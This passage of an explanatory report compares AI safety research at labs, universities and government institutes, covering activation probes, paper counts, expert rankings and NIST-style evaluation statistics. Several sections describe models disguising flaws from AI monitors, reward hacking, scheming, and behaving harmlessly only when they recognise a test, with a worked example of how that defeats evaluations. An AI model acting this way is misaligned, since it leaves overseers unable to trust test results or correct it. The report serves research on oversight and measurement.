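4. The researchers test the strong model on further questions and mark it against the true answers.
5. They train another copy of the strong model on true answers to find out how well it could have done.

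Suppose the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 90% with a perfect teacher and 80% with the weak model as its teacher. With the weak teacher, the strong model has recovered (80 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or two-thirds, of the gap. If it had copied the weak model's mistakes exactly, it would have scored 60% and recovered nothing.

A student can beat its teacher because a large model may already have learned a lot about the task, and training on even poor labels can direct it toward what the researchers want. Systematic mistakes by the teacher are more dangerous than random ones because the student can learn the pattern in them. If the teacher always accepts confident answers, for example, the student may learn to be confident instead of correct. As with sandwiching, researchers can check the method only on tasks with known answers.

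Officials can use a capability test to learn what one model can do today, whereas this experiment produces a method for training future models and some evidence about when the method works. The problem also suits automation because each attempt gets a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its autonomous AI agents had outperformed human researchers on it.

### Reading a model's internal activity

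An *activation probe* is one of the simplest interpretability tools. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to detect something specific, such as whether the model is writing code with a security flaw. To build one, researchers:

1. collect examples of secure and insecure code, and label them;
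2. run the model on each example and record the activations at one layer;
3. find a weight for each number, so that the weighted total is high for insecure code and low for secure code;
4. check the probe on examples that they did not use to build it;
5. run it while the model works, and send anything with a high score for review.

A common formula for the score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, their weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and b is −1. Then w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of about 0.73. If the threshold is 0.7, the probe flags the code.

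The alternative is to have another AI system read the code. But that system may be too weak to spot a subtle flaw, and the model writing the code could disguise the flaw. Anthropic thinks it would be harder for a model to control its activations. The main worry about probes is that researchers usually have to build them from artificial examples, so they may not recognise real ones. A probe for lying is especially difficult to build, because researchers need examples in which they are sure the model is lying. And although a probe can detect a pattern that goes with insecure code, it does not show why the model wrote the code that way.

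Google DeepMind now uses probes as one of its defences against misuse of Gemini. Shah and Farquhar report that its interpretability team helped build them. The same research could therefore count as interpretability or as protection against misuse.

### Academic problem lists

The best-known early list came from labs and universities together. Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise its five problems:

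- *negative side effects*, where a system does damage on the way to its goal;
- *reward hacking*, where it scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
- *scalable oversight*;
- *safe exploration*, or learning without trying anything disastrous;
- *distributional shift*, where conditions differ from those in training.

All five are problems with a system's own behaviour, and none is mainly about criminals using it.

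In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger took a broader approach in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, examining 29 existing research areas for their possible benefit to human survival. They described a scenario to motivate each one and warned that the research itself could create risks.

Funders influence what academics study too. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out the 2026 priorities of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, with input from experts at universities, companies and non-profits. Schmidt Sciences also welcomes proposals outside its listed questions if they advance the same scientific aims. This gives academics more freedom than AI Forge, which requires each proposal to address a listed challenge.

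### Safety research and ethics research

Many academics who worry about AI would not describe their work as safety research. AI ethics researchers study problems such as biased decisions, who is accountable for them, and whether affected people can get an explanation. Some argue that safety researchers draw money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that demands for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller describe both arguments without taking a side.

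A search of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 found 6,442 on AI safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. Authors in the same category accounted for 83.1% of collaborations. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both fields, so many researchers do not fit neatly into either field.

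Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to judge how 3,536 papers dealt with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. A paper could count as disengaged just by never mentioning the other field, and most papers in any speciality ignore most other specialities, so the high figure is less surprising than it may seem. The study also found that the two fields share concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

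These studies cast some doubt on the claim that academics concentrate on alignment. In the conference papers, some of which came from company researchers, ethics was slightly more common than safety, even though "safety" also included work on robustness and security. Leaving ethics out of a comparison will make academics look more like the labs than they are.

### How academics differ from labs

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study the incentives behind the split, which they thought would require fieldwork. But some of the pressures on academics are fairly clear. University researchers need publications, and conferences favor new results that fit in one paper. A new benchmark is easier to publish than maintenance work on an old one or a repeat of somebody else's experiment.

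Academics also tend to use smaller models, because few universities can afford to train a frontier model or can access the internals of an existing one. The labs provide some substitutes. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying its open Gemma 3 models, and Anthropic released an open-source version of a model with a hidden objective. Academics can do careful experiments on such models, but they will miss any failure that appears only in more capable ones.

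Theory needs less computing power, and a proof does not go out of date when a company releases a new model. In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues thought that formal methods, the science of deep learning and *agent foundations* (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose) deserved investment, but did not make them part of their main strategy. They thought very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they preferred methods that developers could quickly apply to current models. In an interview quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah said the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. Labs still do some theory. For example, Google DeepMind researchers have proved that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world they act in.

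Labs can study failures that outsiders have had no chance to see. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed in new ways while OpenAI staff used it on long tasks. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access, built new tests and added monitoring. Labs can also quickly turn research results into product changes. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher Alignment Science* describes a team that both publishes research and builds promising techniques into the models OpenAI releases.

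The labs can also choose when to publish. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduced a blog for work that is too early or too narrow for a full paper. Such posts would do little for most academic careers. But a lab can also withhold results. The Google DeepMind oversight team puts most of its effort into experiments on debate. By July 2026 it had not published the recent ones, so academics working on the same method could not check or build on the results.

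Some lab research is closer to the social questions that academics and governments study. The Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic runs separately from its alignment team, studies the economic effects of AI, threats and resilience, how people use AI systems, and AI's role in research and development. Anthropic (2026) says the institute will use information available only inside a frontier lab. The company will decide how much of that information to share with outside researchers.

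## How large the difference is when it is counted

Labs put a larger share of their published safety research into alignment and interpretability than UK AISI's agenda does, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the counting method. The best-known count covers papers that three labs published up to July 2024. Newer counts cover more papers and show much more work on testing. None of these counts includes government institutes as a group, so comparing them with labs means combining figures that don't match well.

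### Company papers from 2022 to 2024

For the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Their study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, covered research on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. It excluded some work that governments care about, such as using AI to defend computer networks and dealing with a model's risks after its release.

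The researchers read through the companies' websites by hand and wrote a program to search a large preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They assigned each paper to the one category, out of eleven, that best fitted its title and abstract. They then used a language model to check their choices and changed some of them as a result.

The first version of the study had 61 papers, and the corrected version has 80.

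| Approach | What researchers try to do | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including on tasks that people struggle to judge | 21 | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 17 | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 |
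| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 7 | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts by AI systems to gain power | 3 | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 2 | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find new ways to build AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 0 | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | 1 |
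| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0 |
| AI control | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0 |

In the corrected version, human feedback made up 39% of the papers, interpretability 24%, robustness 13% and safety evaluations 11%. The top two categories made up 50 of the 80 papers (62.5%), compared with 38 of 61 (62.3%) in the first version, so the correction hardly affected the main result.

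That result doesn't mean 62.5% of the labs' safety work was about preventing AI systems from turning against people, because the human feedback category includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. RLHF began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more useful. The figures for "labs" can mostly describe one lab. For example, Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first version.

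The zeros are also misleading. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between AI systems, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation. Delaney and colleagues knew about this work, but their search missed it for reasons such as a first author from another organization or a title without the search keywords.

Delaney and colleagues also could not count research that the companies kept private. A company might not publish research because it would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody wanted to write the paper. They thought companies were especially likely to hold back work on robustness, since a paper about defences can help people get past them. The count therefore probably understates work on misuse more than work on interpretability, which is fairly safe to publish.

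### What companies have reason to study

To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its products more useful.

All three incentives favor reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or help with crimes and produces results that customers like. Debate is in the same category but does little for current products, so companies were expected to prefer methods that improve products sooner. The incentives for interpretability are weaker. Few customers notice it, although it may attract technical staff. It could help a company comply with rules that require it to explain AI decisions, but it could also make governments more willing to introduce such rules.

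Companies have a good reason to work on evaluations, because regulators increasingly ask for them, but companies also have a reason to design tests that are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues concluded that governments and philanthropists should support evaluations regardless of how much the companies were doing. On this view, a government institute that works on the same tests as a lab isn't necessarily wasting its money.

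They expected companies to keep neglecting three areas:

- *Model organisms of misalignment* could bring bad publicity and legal liability, with little benefit to products.
- *Multi-agent safety* concerns accidents in which it is hard to say whose system was at fault, so no single company has much reason to prevent them.
- *Safety by design* could take many years, and might mean giving up deep learning, the method behind today's leading models.

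The first prediction now looks doubtful, at least for Anthropic, whose AuditBench is a set of model organisms. Delaney and colleagues said Anthropic might continue model organism research even against its incentives, since its researchers pioneered it. They left the companies' values out of the analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of topics. Safety by design already had £59 million of public money through ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

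### Newer counts

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about safety or reliability. A model sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories.

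Alignment and testing were the companies' two main subjects, and both were growing quickly. In the 2024 count, by contrast, evaluations came a distant fourth. The counts differ partly because Strauss and colleagues classed ordinary performance benchmarks as testing, along with tests for dangerous abilities. But they left out system cards, the documents in which companies report their tests of new models, so labs may do even more evaluation than this count includes. Universities gave more attention than companies to ethics and bias.

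*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a newer count from Arb Research, covers the whole field for the year to November 2025. It lists papers and posts from labs, academics and non-profits by research agenda, with about 770 listings in all. Interpretability has 202 listings and evaluations have 183, roughly a quarter each. AI control has 22 and unlearning has 18.

Many of the evaluations study the AI system's own conduct. In the *Shallow review*, the five headings on deception, scheming, deliberate underperformance, hidden messages and models' awareness of their situation have 45 listings in total, while weapons of mass destruction has only six. That count is low partly because the editors excluded misuse, policy and standards. The review is good evidence that the field does a lot of testing, but it doesn't reliably show how many researchers share governments' other priorities.

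According to the editors' *Methodology* page, the same paper can appear under several agendas, so there can be more listings than papers. The review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to 800 in 2025, but the editors say this was partly because they looked harder. They estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year.

### What specialists ranked highest

Counting papers doesn't show whether researchers think the field is working on the right problems. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas from a list of 105. Each person rated only areas they knew about, on a scale from 1 to 5, according to how far they agreed with two statements:

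- *Importance:* solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability:* about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied each area's average ratings for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. For example, evaluations of cyber abilities averaged 4.5 and 4.25, which gives 19.13. They ranked the 76 areas that at least three people had rated for both.

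| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
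| 5 | Evaluations of cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| 60 | Finding features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 69 | Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |

Six of the top ten areas involve evaluating dangerous abilities. Some of the methods labs had published most about, such as analysing a model's internal circuits and training on AI feedback, ranked near the bottom. Of the 43 respondents who gave information about themselves, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government, so the result didn't come from government employees voting for their own work.

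The experts seem to share governments' emphasis on measurement, but their view of misuse is more mixed. They gave high ratings to tests for weapons and cyber abilities, but defending models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) ranked 51st and limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks ranked 62nd. They also wanted tests for deception and scheming, which are central to the labs' alignment research.

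The definition of tractability favored evaluations, because two years and $10 million will pay for a good set of tests but may not settle a hard theoretical question. Debate scored almost the same for importance as evaluation methods in general (4.10 and 4.14), but ranked 18 places lower because respondents thought progress would be harder to achieve with that time and money. Some kinds of computer security had the same problem. Restricting access to a model's weights, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that governments could provide the larger, longer-term funding that such work needs.

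The exact ranking means little because so few people gave ratings. The researchers invited 515 people, and about one in ten took part. Only three rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one more person had given it a 3, its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise score to 19.13, putting it in a tie for fourth. No area of fairness, accountability, ethics or privacy had enough ratings to be ranked, so we can't use the survey to compare those subjects with evaluations.

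### Comparing the labs with UK AISI

Two of the eleven programmes in UK AISI's agenda (18%), alignment and control, are about misaligned AI, or three (27%) counting the programme on autonomous systems. Human feedback and interpretability made up 62.5% of the lab papers in the 2024 count, so on this simple comparison the labs' share looks two to three times as large.

But those percentages cover different subjects. Half of the British 18% is control, on which the labs had no papers in the count. Nearly two-fifths of the 50 lab papers are on interpretability, which has no programme of its own at UK AISI. Counting all the lab papers on human feedback, power-seeking, honesty, model organisms, safety by design and control would match the subjects better, and would give 40 of 80, or 50%. Including interpretability would raise that to 59, or 74%. The gap is then between 23 percentage points (50%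 against 27%) and 56 (74% against 18%).

The counts also use different units, programmes and papers. A programme counts once whether it has two researchers or forty, while a productive team can publish ten papers in the time another team takes to build one test. Google DeepMind's teams are a closer match for UK AISI's programmes. The *Shallow review* lists seven: amplified oversight, interpretability, automated alignment research, causal incentives, loss of control, risk assessment and mitigations. The first five (71%) mostly work on alignment, control or interpretability. The gap therefore doesn't come only from comparing programmes with papers, though this is just one lab and the list doesn't give team sizes.

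Counting staff instead of programmes could change the answer a lot. Suppose an institute has 100 researchers, with 40 on alignment and control and 60 spread over nine other programmes. Alignment and control would be two of its 11 programmes, or 18%, but would have 40% of its staff. In the *Shallow review*, "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting models to behave better, has 18 listings, or about 2% of the total. Yet the editors estimate that it occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, because most labs do it as part of making their products.

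Counting money or computing power would give different results again. Theorists need little funding beyond their salaries, while a team that repeatedly tests a frontier model may spend more on computing than on people. Theory would therefore look smaller in a count by spending than in a count by staff.

Citation counts are not a neutral measure either. In the data that Strauss and colleagues collected on all generative AI research, universities had 70% of the papers but companies had 60% of the citations. The data also omitted the 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper on RLHF. The OpenAI papers they did count had 17,709 citations in total.

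### How to make a fairer count

A fair comparison would start with the same kinds of document from each side over the same period. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, but even a collection that large will miss government test reports and lab blog posts that never went to a conference. Keyword searches can also miss relevant work. O'Brien and colleagues put "Reliability & Security" in the title of their survey, but the version for the ICML machine-learning conference has "Safety & Security", so a title search for "safety" would find only the ICML version.

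Both sides' work then needs to be sorted into one set of categories, fixed in advance. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) would be a reasonable place to start, because people from UK AISI, the EU AI Office and the main labs took part. Each item should have one label for its method, such as "evaluation", and another for its purpose, such as "misalignment". *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) uses a single taxonomy to compare different bodies' work, but it lists "alignment" as a keyword under evaluation and red-teaming, which would hide the difference being measured.

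Two people should sort every item independently, ideally without seeing who wrote it, and report how often they agree, allowing for agreement by chance. Suppose each person labels 60 of 100 items "misalignment" and 40 "other", and they agree on 80. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on about 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of items. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With that score, they should probably clarify their definitions and try again before drawing conclusions from a small gap. A language model could serve as an extra check, but two copies of the same model would not be independent coders.

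Finally, the coders need a rule for items that fit more than one category. Delaney and colleagues chose the single best fit, Roytburg and Miller used a separate "mixed" label, and the *Shallow review* lists an item in every place it belongs. Suppose 40 of 100 items are only about misuse, 30 are only about misalignment and 30 are about both. Under a best-fit rule, misalignment's share could be anything from 30% to 60%, depending on the coders' judgement. If they split each shared item equally, it is 45%. The simplest solution is to use the equal split for the main figure and publish the lowest and highest possible figures beside it. If the labs' lowest figure is above the governments' highest, the overlap between categories can't explain the gap.

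## How measurement science shapes government work on AI evaluation

The United States put its AI safety centre inside NIST, a measurement agency, which helps explain why so much of the centre's work is about tests and standards. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) says NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. For example, NIST sells food laboratories jars of peanut butter whose contents it has measured very carefully. A laboratory that gets a different figure for the fat knows its own instrument is off. NIST doesn't decide how much fat peanut butter should contain, and it takes much the same approach to AI.

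### The example of face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. In the simplest test, the software compares two photographs and scores how alike they are. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person.

The software can make two kinds of mistake. A false match occurs when it treats two people as the same person, which at an airport could let someone through on a stolen passport. A false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise that someone is the same person, which delays an honest traveller. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so a single figure for "accuracy" would hide the trade-off that matters most to a border agency.

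In 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others, though some had much smaller differences. If NIST had measured only overall accuracy, these differences could have gone unnoticed.

The same steps apply to AI models. The table uses the household assistant that pays a family's bills.

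| Step | Face recognition | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Define what to measure | Whether two photographs show the same person | Whether the assistant pays the right amount to the right company |
| Validate the test | Use photographs like those taken at a real border | Include blurred bills, duplicates and fakes |
| State the uncertainty | Give error rates with a margin of error | Give a range around the score |
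| Set a baseline | Compare with rival software or human examiners | Count how many bills the family gets right unaided |
| Report so that others can repeat it | Publish the method and thresholds | Record the model version, instructions and marking rules |

### CAISI's open questions

In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. They list 21 open questions.

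Eleven of the questions fall under *Validity*. Some are about construct validity. For example, a benchmark may measure accuracy on a set of maths problems, while people report the result as "mathematical reasoning". Keller and colleagues also want tests that can separate average reliability from the best and worst cases. An assistant that pays 98 of 100 bills correctly is reliable on average, but sending the other two payments to a fraudster is a serious failure.

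Other validity questions are about whether results carry over to new settings, and in particular whether tests before a model's release predict what happens afterwards. Benchmark scores can also change with the wording of a question, and a model may have seen the answers in training. The last two validity questions are about new instruments. One is when a model's reasoning or internal activations give a more reliable measurement than its answers alone, and the other is when one AI system should test another. Labs study both under interpretability and scalable oversight.

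*Interpretation* has six questions about uncertainty, baselines, comparisons and reporting. A diagnostic tool that is right 80% of the time may be impressive or useless, depending on how often doctors are right about the same patients. Evaluators also need ways to rank models fairly and to reconcile conflicting benchmark results.

*Measurement in the field* has four questions. One is how AI changes outcomes over time, such as whether it helps people do laboratory biology, which uplift studies can test. Another is how to measure the causal effect of safeguards. Suppose a developer adds a classifier to block fraudsters, and reports of fraud fall by 20%. The classifier may have worked, or the fraudsters may have moved to another model. The developer could find out by switching the classifier on for a random half of its users, but that would mean deliberately leaving the other half without it.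 The other two questions are how to track long interactions between people and AI, and how to involve users, specialists and the public in assessments.

None of the 21 questions is about how to make a model behave better. Few agendas show the division between government and lab research more clearly, even though the two share some techniques.

### Guidance and shared practices

CAISI has started to turn parts of this list into voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The draft covers standard sets of tasks that a computer can mark. NIST accepts that these can't meet every goal, but they are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

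Other guidance deals with problems that a fixed benchmark can miss. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* introduced a draft four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own aims. NIST also runs a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which is unrelated to the British funder ARIA. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme combines experts' judgements with feedback from human testers to see how models perform in varied real-world conditions.

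The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has adopted much of the American approach. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on a preliminary list of practices, which NIST said reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The network then completed its first full guidance, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced after a meeting in Seoul in July. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on NIST's January draft and is meant for outside evaluators, who often have to use tests that others wrote.

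The network's guidance mostly covers what models can do. It excludes uplift studies, attacks on safeguards and *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It leaves most problems specific to testing AI agents to other documents. The network warns that automation can distort a test, because evaluators may gradually favour tasks that a machine can easily score.

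### One test from question to number

Suppose a tax office wants a model to draft replies to taxpayers for its staff to check. Under the network's practices, the evaluators first write down that purpose and then define what they want to measure. They might choose "gives the correct answer to an individual's question about income tax", since "good at tax" is too vague, and note that this excludes business taxes. They score knowledge of the rules separately from arithmetic, so that strength in one doesn't hide weakness in the other.

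Next, the evaluators look for an existing set of questions. They read some of them, check that leading models don't all score close to 100%, and consider whether the models could have trained on the answers. They choose a private set of 200 questions, with four for trying things out, 146 for improving the instructions and settings, and 50 for the final test. These groups must be kept separate, because if an evaluator tries twenty prompts on the final 50 questions and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

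Another AI system marks the answers, and staff mark a sample themselves to check that their marks agree with the system's. The evaluators also read some of the transcripts, because an apparent failure may be a refusal or a formatting error, and an apparent success may be an answer that the model found online.

The model gets 30 of the 50 questions right, or 60%. If the questions are independent and represent the ones taxpayers ask, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 0.069. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 percentage points, in each direction, so it runs from about 46% to 74%.

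Suppose a rival model gets 35 right, or 70%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50), or about 0.095. The rival's advantage is 10 points, give or take 19. It could be anywhere from 9 points worse to 29 points better, so the tax office shouldn't choose it on this evidence alone.

The evaluators can get a more precise estimate by comparing the models question by question. Suppose both models get 27 questions right, the rival alone gets another 8, and the first model alone gets another 3. The interval for the rival's advantage narrows to between −3 and 23 points, which still includes zero. If each model answered a separate set of questions, the evaluators would need about 350 questions per model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 70% accuracy.

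A baseline from trained staff may be more useful to the tax office than a second model. If the staff answer the same number of questions and get 80% right, they lead the first model by 20 points, with an interval from about 2 to 38. That is fairly good evidence that the staff are better, but not of how much better.

All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the 50 questions cover ten family situations, with five questions about each, and the model gets all five right or all five wrong in each situation. The evaluators then have ten pieces of evidence instead of 50, and the interval around 60% widens to roughly 30% to 90%.

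The final report should give the score and its interval, along with the model version, instructions, settings and marking rules that others would need to repeat the test. The evaluators should also keep the full logs. CAISI's record on openness is mixed. ABC News reported in early November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST released the centre's draft guidance on uplift later that month.

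### What the 60% refers to

The tax office also has to decide whether it wants to measure the model's accuracy on those 50 questions or on all questions like them. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises statistical guidance from February 2026, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalised accuracy*. Suppose the model always gets the same 30 questions right and the same 20 wrong. Repeating the test a thousand times would show that its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%. But the repeats would add no information about other questions, so the interval for generalised accuracy would still be 46% to 74%. Even if two models clearly differ on a benchmark, there may therefore be no evidence that they would differ on new questions.

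NIST recommends considering a *generalised linear mixed model*, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method often gives more precise results than a simple average but requires more assumptions about the questions.

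NIST tried this approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A set of models averaged about 83% on two other tasks, table reading and logic. They were less consistent when they answered the same logic question repeatedly, which matters to a user who asks a question only once.

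### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often look for rare events. If evaluators run a model 300 times and it never does anything harmful, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harmful behavior is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 harmless runs would still be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

That may not be very reassuring for a model that people use millions of times. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 clean runs. Those runs would also have to be independent and resemble real use.

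### The evaluation platform and agent standards

In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which works much like its face recognition tests. Some participants supply a private dataset and a task, and others supply models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data, so developers can't train on the answers. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

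The platform is still small. According to a road map by NIST (2026), it started with three tests and results from a single model, though the agency hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually. NIST plans to publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty. Participation is voluntary, and none of the initial tasks tests for dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour. Outsiders can't inspect the hidden questions, so they have to trust NIST and its data providers that the questions measure the right thing.

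A standard is more ambitious than a test because it gives different companies a common way to build or check something. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. If a household assistant sends a bank a payment request, the bank needs to know whose assistant it is and what it has permission to do.

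This work is at an early stage. Schlenoff reported that by mid-2026 NIST had received more than 600 emails about its paper on agents' identities, but there were still no consensus standards for agents. NIST mostly presents the initiative as a way to encourage adoption, but it also overlaps with alignment. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* listed models that "pursue misaligned objectives" as a security risk, even when nobody is attacking them.

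CAISI's tests of agents show why a standard needs a valid measurement behind it. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March 2026 that the centre had built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tested whether attackers could hijack agents working there. Security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt when an attack fails. Buyers want to know how well a model resists a determined attacker, which a fixed list of attacks does not measure. CAISI therefore built a system that keeps improving its attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break each model.

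### The limits of testing behaviour

One objection to this work is that measuring a fault doesn't fix it. NIST's 2019 report on face recognition didn't correct any errors itself, but it helped buyers choose better software, and the best developers' results showed that large differences in false match rates between demographic groups were avoidable. But buyers can't avoid a fault that every model has. If no developer knows how to make a very capable model reliably honest, a better test of honesty will only measure the problem more precisely, and the government could have spent that money on looking for a solution.

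Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The network tells evaluators to report any sign of this in a model's output, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure how often that happens.

A model that recognises tests can undermine the statistics. Suppose it does something harmful in 5% of the cases where it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, evaluators will see harm in only 0.5% of runs. There is then a 22% chance that 300 runs will show no harm, in which case the evaluators will conclude that the rate is below 1% when in real use it is 5%. More runs would give them a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate, not the rate in real use. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the harm.

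Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, monitor models in real use and look for warning signs in the models' internal activations. Reading activations requires interpretability research, which labs and academics do more of than governments do, so better measurement depends partly on their work.

Nobody can tell whether an alignment method works without a valid measure. Suppose a developer tries a new way of training a model to be honest. The model lied in 10 of 100 tests before the training and in 5 of 100 different tests afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points, so the training may have had no effect. Or it may have taught the model to recognise tests for lying, in which case the score has improved but the model is as dishonest as before. A developer who can't distinguish these possibilities from a real improvement in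 honesty could spend years refining a method that doesn't work.

This is a good argument for public spending on measurement, but it supports some measurements much more than others. Alignment researchers need to know what a model will do when it has a choice and there is no sign that anyone is checking. The network's guidance and the first AITE tasks are mostly about what models can do, which is easier to test but less useful for judging whether alignment has worked.

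## Why governments put misuse and national security first

Governments know far more about criminals, hackers and hostile states than about AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. Police have investigated fraud for generations, and intelligence agencies have tracked weapons programmes for decades. No agency had comparable experience with misaligned AI when the first safety institutes opened. Governments probably started with misuse in large part because they could turn what they already knew into tests.

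### From a threat to a test

The process has roughly five steps. Take bank fraud as an example:

1. *Describe the attack.* Police explain how fraudsters find victims, what they tell them and where most frauds fail.
2. *List the skills.* Researchers and fraud specialists work out that a fraudster must choose likely victims, write a convincing letter, deal with suspicious replies and move the money.
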